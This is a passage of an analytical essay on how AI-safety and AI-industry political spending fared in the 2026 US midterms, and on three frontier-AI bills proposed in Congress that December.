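Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and flipped more than 40 House seats. The AI networks' results mostly followed party lines. The Democrats Public First backed won, including Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, with Pete Ricketts of Nebraska the main exception. Leading the Future lost three competitive races, all in support of Republicans.

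If the money had decided these races, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. In one Florida district, Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer, and Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz. Moskowitz, the industry's candidate, beat Singer, the safety candidate, in a year that was otherwise bad for the industry.

All ten candidates the populists opposed lost, so their record looks the most impressive. But Gage warns that most of the ten were Republicans, whom the wave might have defeated anyway. The wave less easily explains the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

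The losses of safety-backed Republicans still matter. AI safety groups had tried to show Republican politicians that supporting AI rules would earn them help in elections. The groups gave that help, but most of the Republicans they backed lost. Advocates therefore begin 2027 with more allies in the Democratic Party but few new ones in the Republican Party, which makes it easier for opponents to treat AI safety as a partisan cause.

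Scott Wiener's election to Congress from San Francisco is more informative about EA's reputation. Critics of SB 1047 spent the summer of 2024 publicising his links to effective altruists. He won even though his voters live where people know the movement best and many work for companies that fought his bill. His win shows that a politician could be closely identified with EA's favourite cause and still advance. It is weak evidence that voters approved of his AI bills, because a Democrat with a long record on housing and other local issues could have won in San Francisco for many other reasons.

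Voters also opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. According to the summary of *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), anger about data centres helped Democrats win. But people who vote against a data centre may be thinking of electricity bills, water or noise, and the exit poll did not separate them from people worried about dangerous models. Advocates gained a public that no longer trusts the industry, but they did not persuade that public of their own argument.

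### Does Anthropic's money count?

Anthropic sells products, so a victory it paid for may not be a victory for AI safety advocates. Its interests became clearer in October, when Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to legislators. Many AI safety advocates criticised the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that it was much weaker than an existing bipartisan bill and might even make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

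One of the critics Hashim cites is Bores. Public First had spent at least $12 million to elect him, but he evidently did not feel bound to support its main donor. Wiener's views are also his own. He introduced SB 1047 before Anthropic supported it, and he weakened the bill partly to satisfy the company. Donors often pick politicians who already agree with them, which makes the money less corrupting but also less influential.

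It seems fair to count these wins as advocates' influence on issues where Anthropic and the advocates agree, such as independent audits or the survival of state laws. People from the AI safety movement helped run Public First and chose to reward legislators who had taken risks for their cause. Where Anthropic and the advocates disagree, the wins are weak evidence of that influence until the new members vote. If those members support Anthropic's version of a policy over a stronger one, the company will have gained more from the election than the movement did.

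In 2022 the movement's money and reputation both depended heavily on one entrepreneur. By 2026 a large part of its political money came from one company, Anthropic, so a scandal there could again damage both the movement's finances and its reputation.

### Three bills in December

The most substantial federal proposals came after the attacks. In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have required large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Four members from both parties joined them seven weeks after the first draft, a pace that *Congress moves at tech pace* described as surprising. By early December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, all described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

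| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who would test models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Power over release | Commerce secretary could block a dangerous model | Government would have to approve each advanced model | Government could block a dangerous model |
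| Limits on the pace of progress | Regulator could require them | No | No |
| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to other people. Its regulator could limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research, so it could in effect ban fully automating that research.

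Trump's officials attacked effective altruists in September because AI leaders were asking to slow AI development. Within three months, a Republican had co-sponsored an outline of legislation that would let the government impose a slowdown. Her co-sponsors advertised it in November as "Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)), although the American and British governments had both dropped the word "safety" when they renamed their AI institutes the year before. If the attacks had made AI safety too unpopular to support openly, the sponsors would have described the legislation differently.

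But none of the bills is law. Even with Democrats in control of Congress from January, supporters will need Republican votes, and Trump can veto whatever they pass. Hashim and colleagues call the bills an "immensely positive sign", but they write for Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. They also see a serious weakness in the SAFE AI Act. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would start almost at once, but most other provisions would not start for 18 months.

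The advocates have also lost a Republican ally for the moment. Obernolte's name is not on the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says the two are still talking. For years, Obernolte had wanted a federal law that would override state AI laws, and Trahan's new version leaves the stronger state laws in force. That disagreement seems a simpler explanation for his absence than the September attacks, which might have made a Republican wary of any bill that effective altruists liked.
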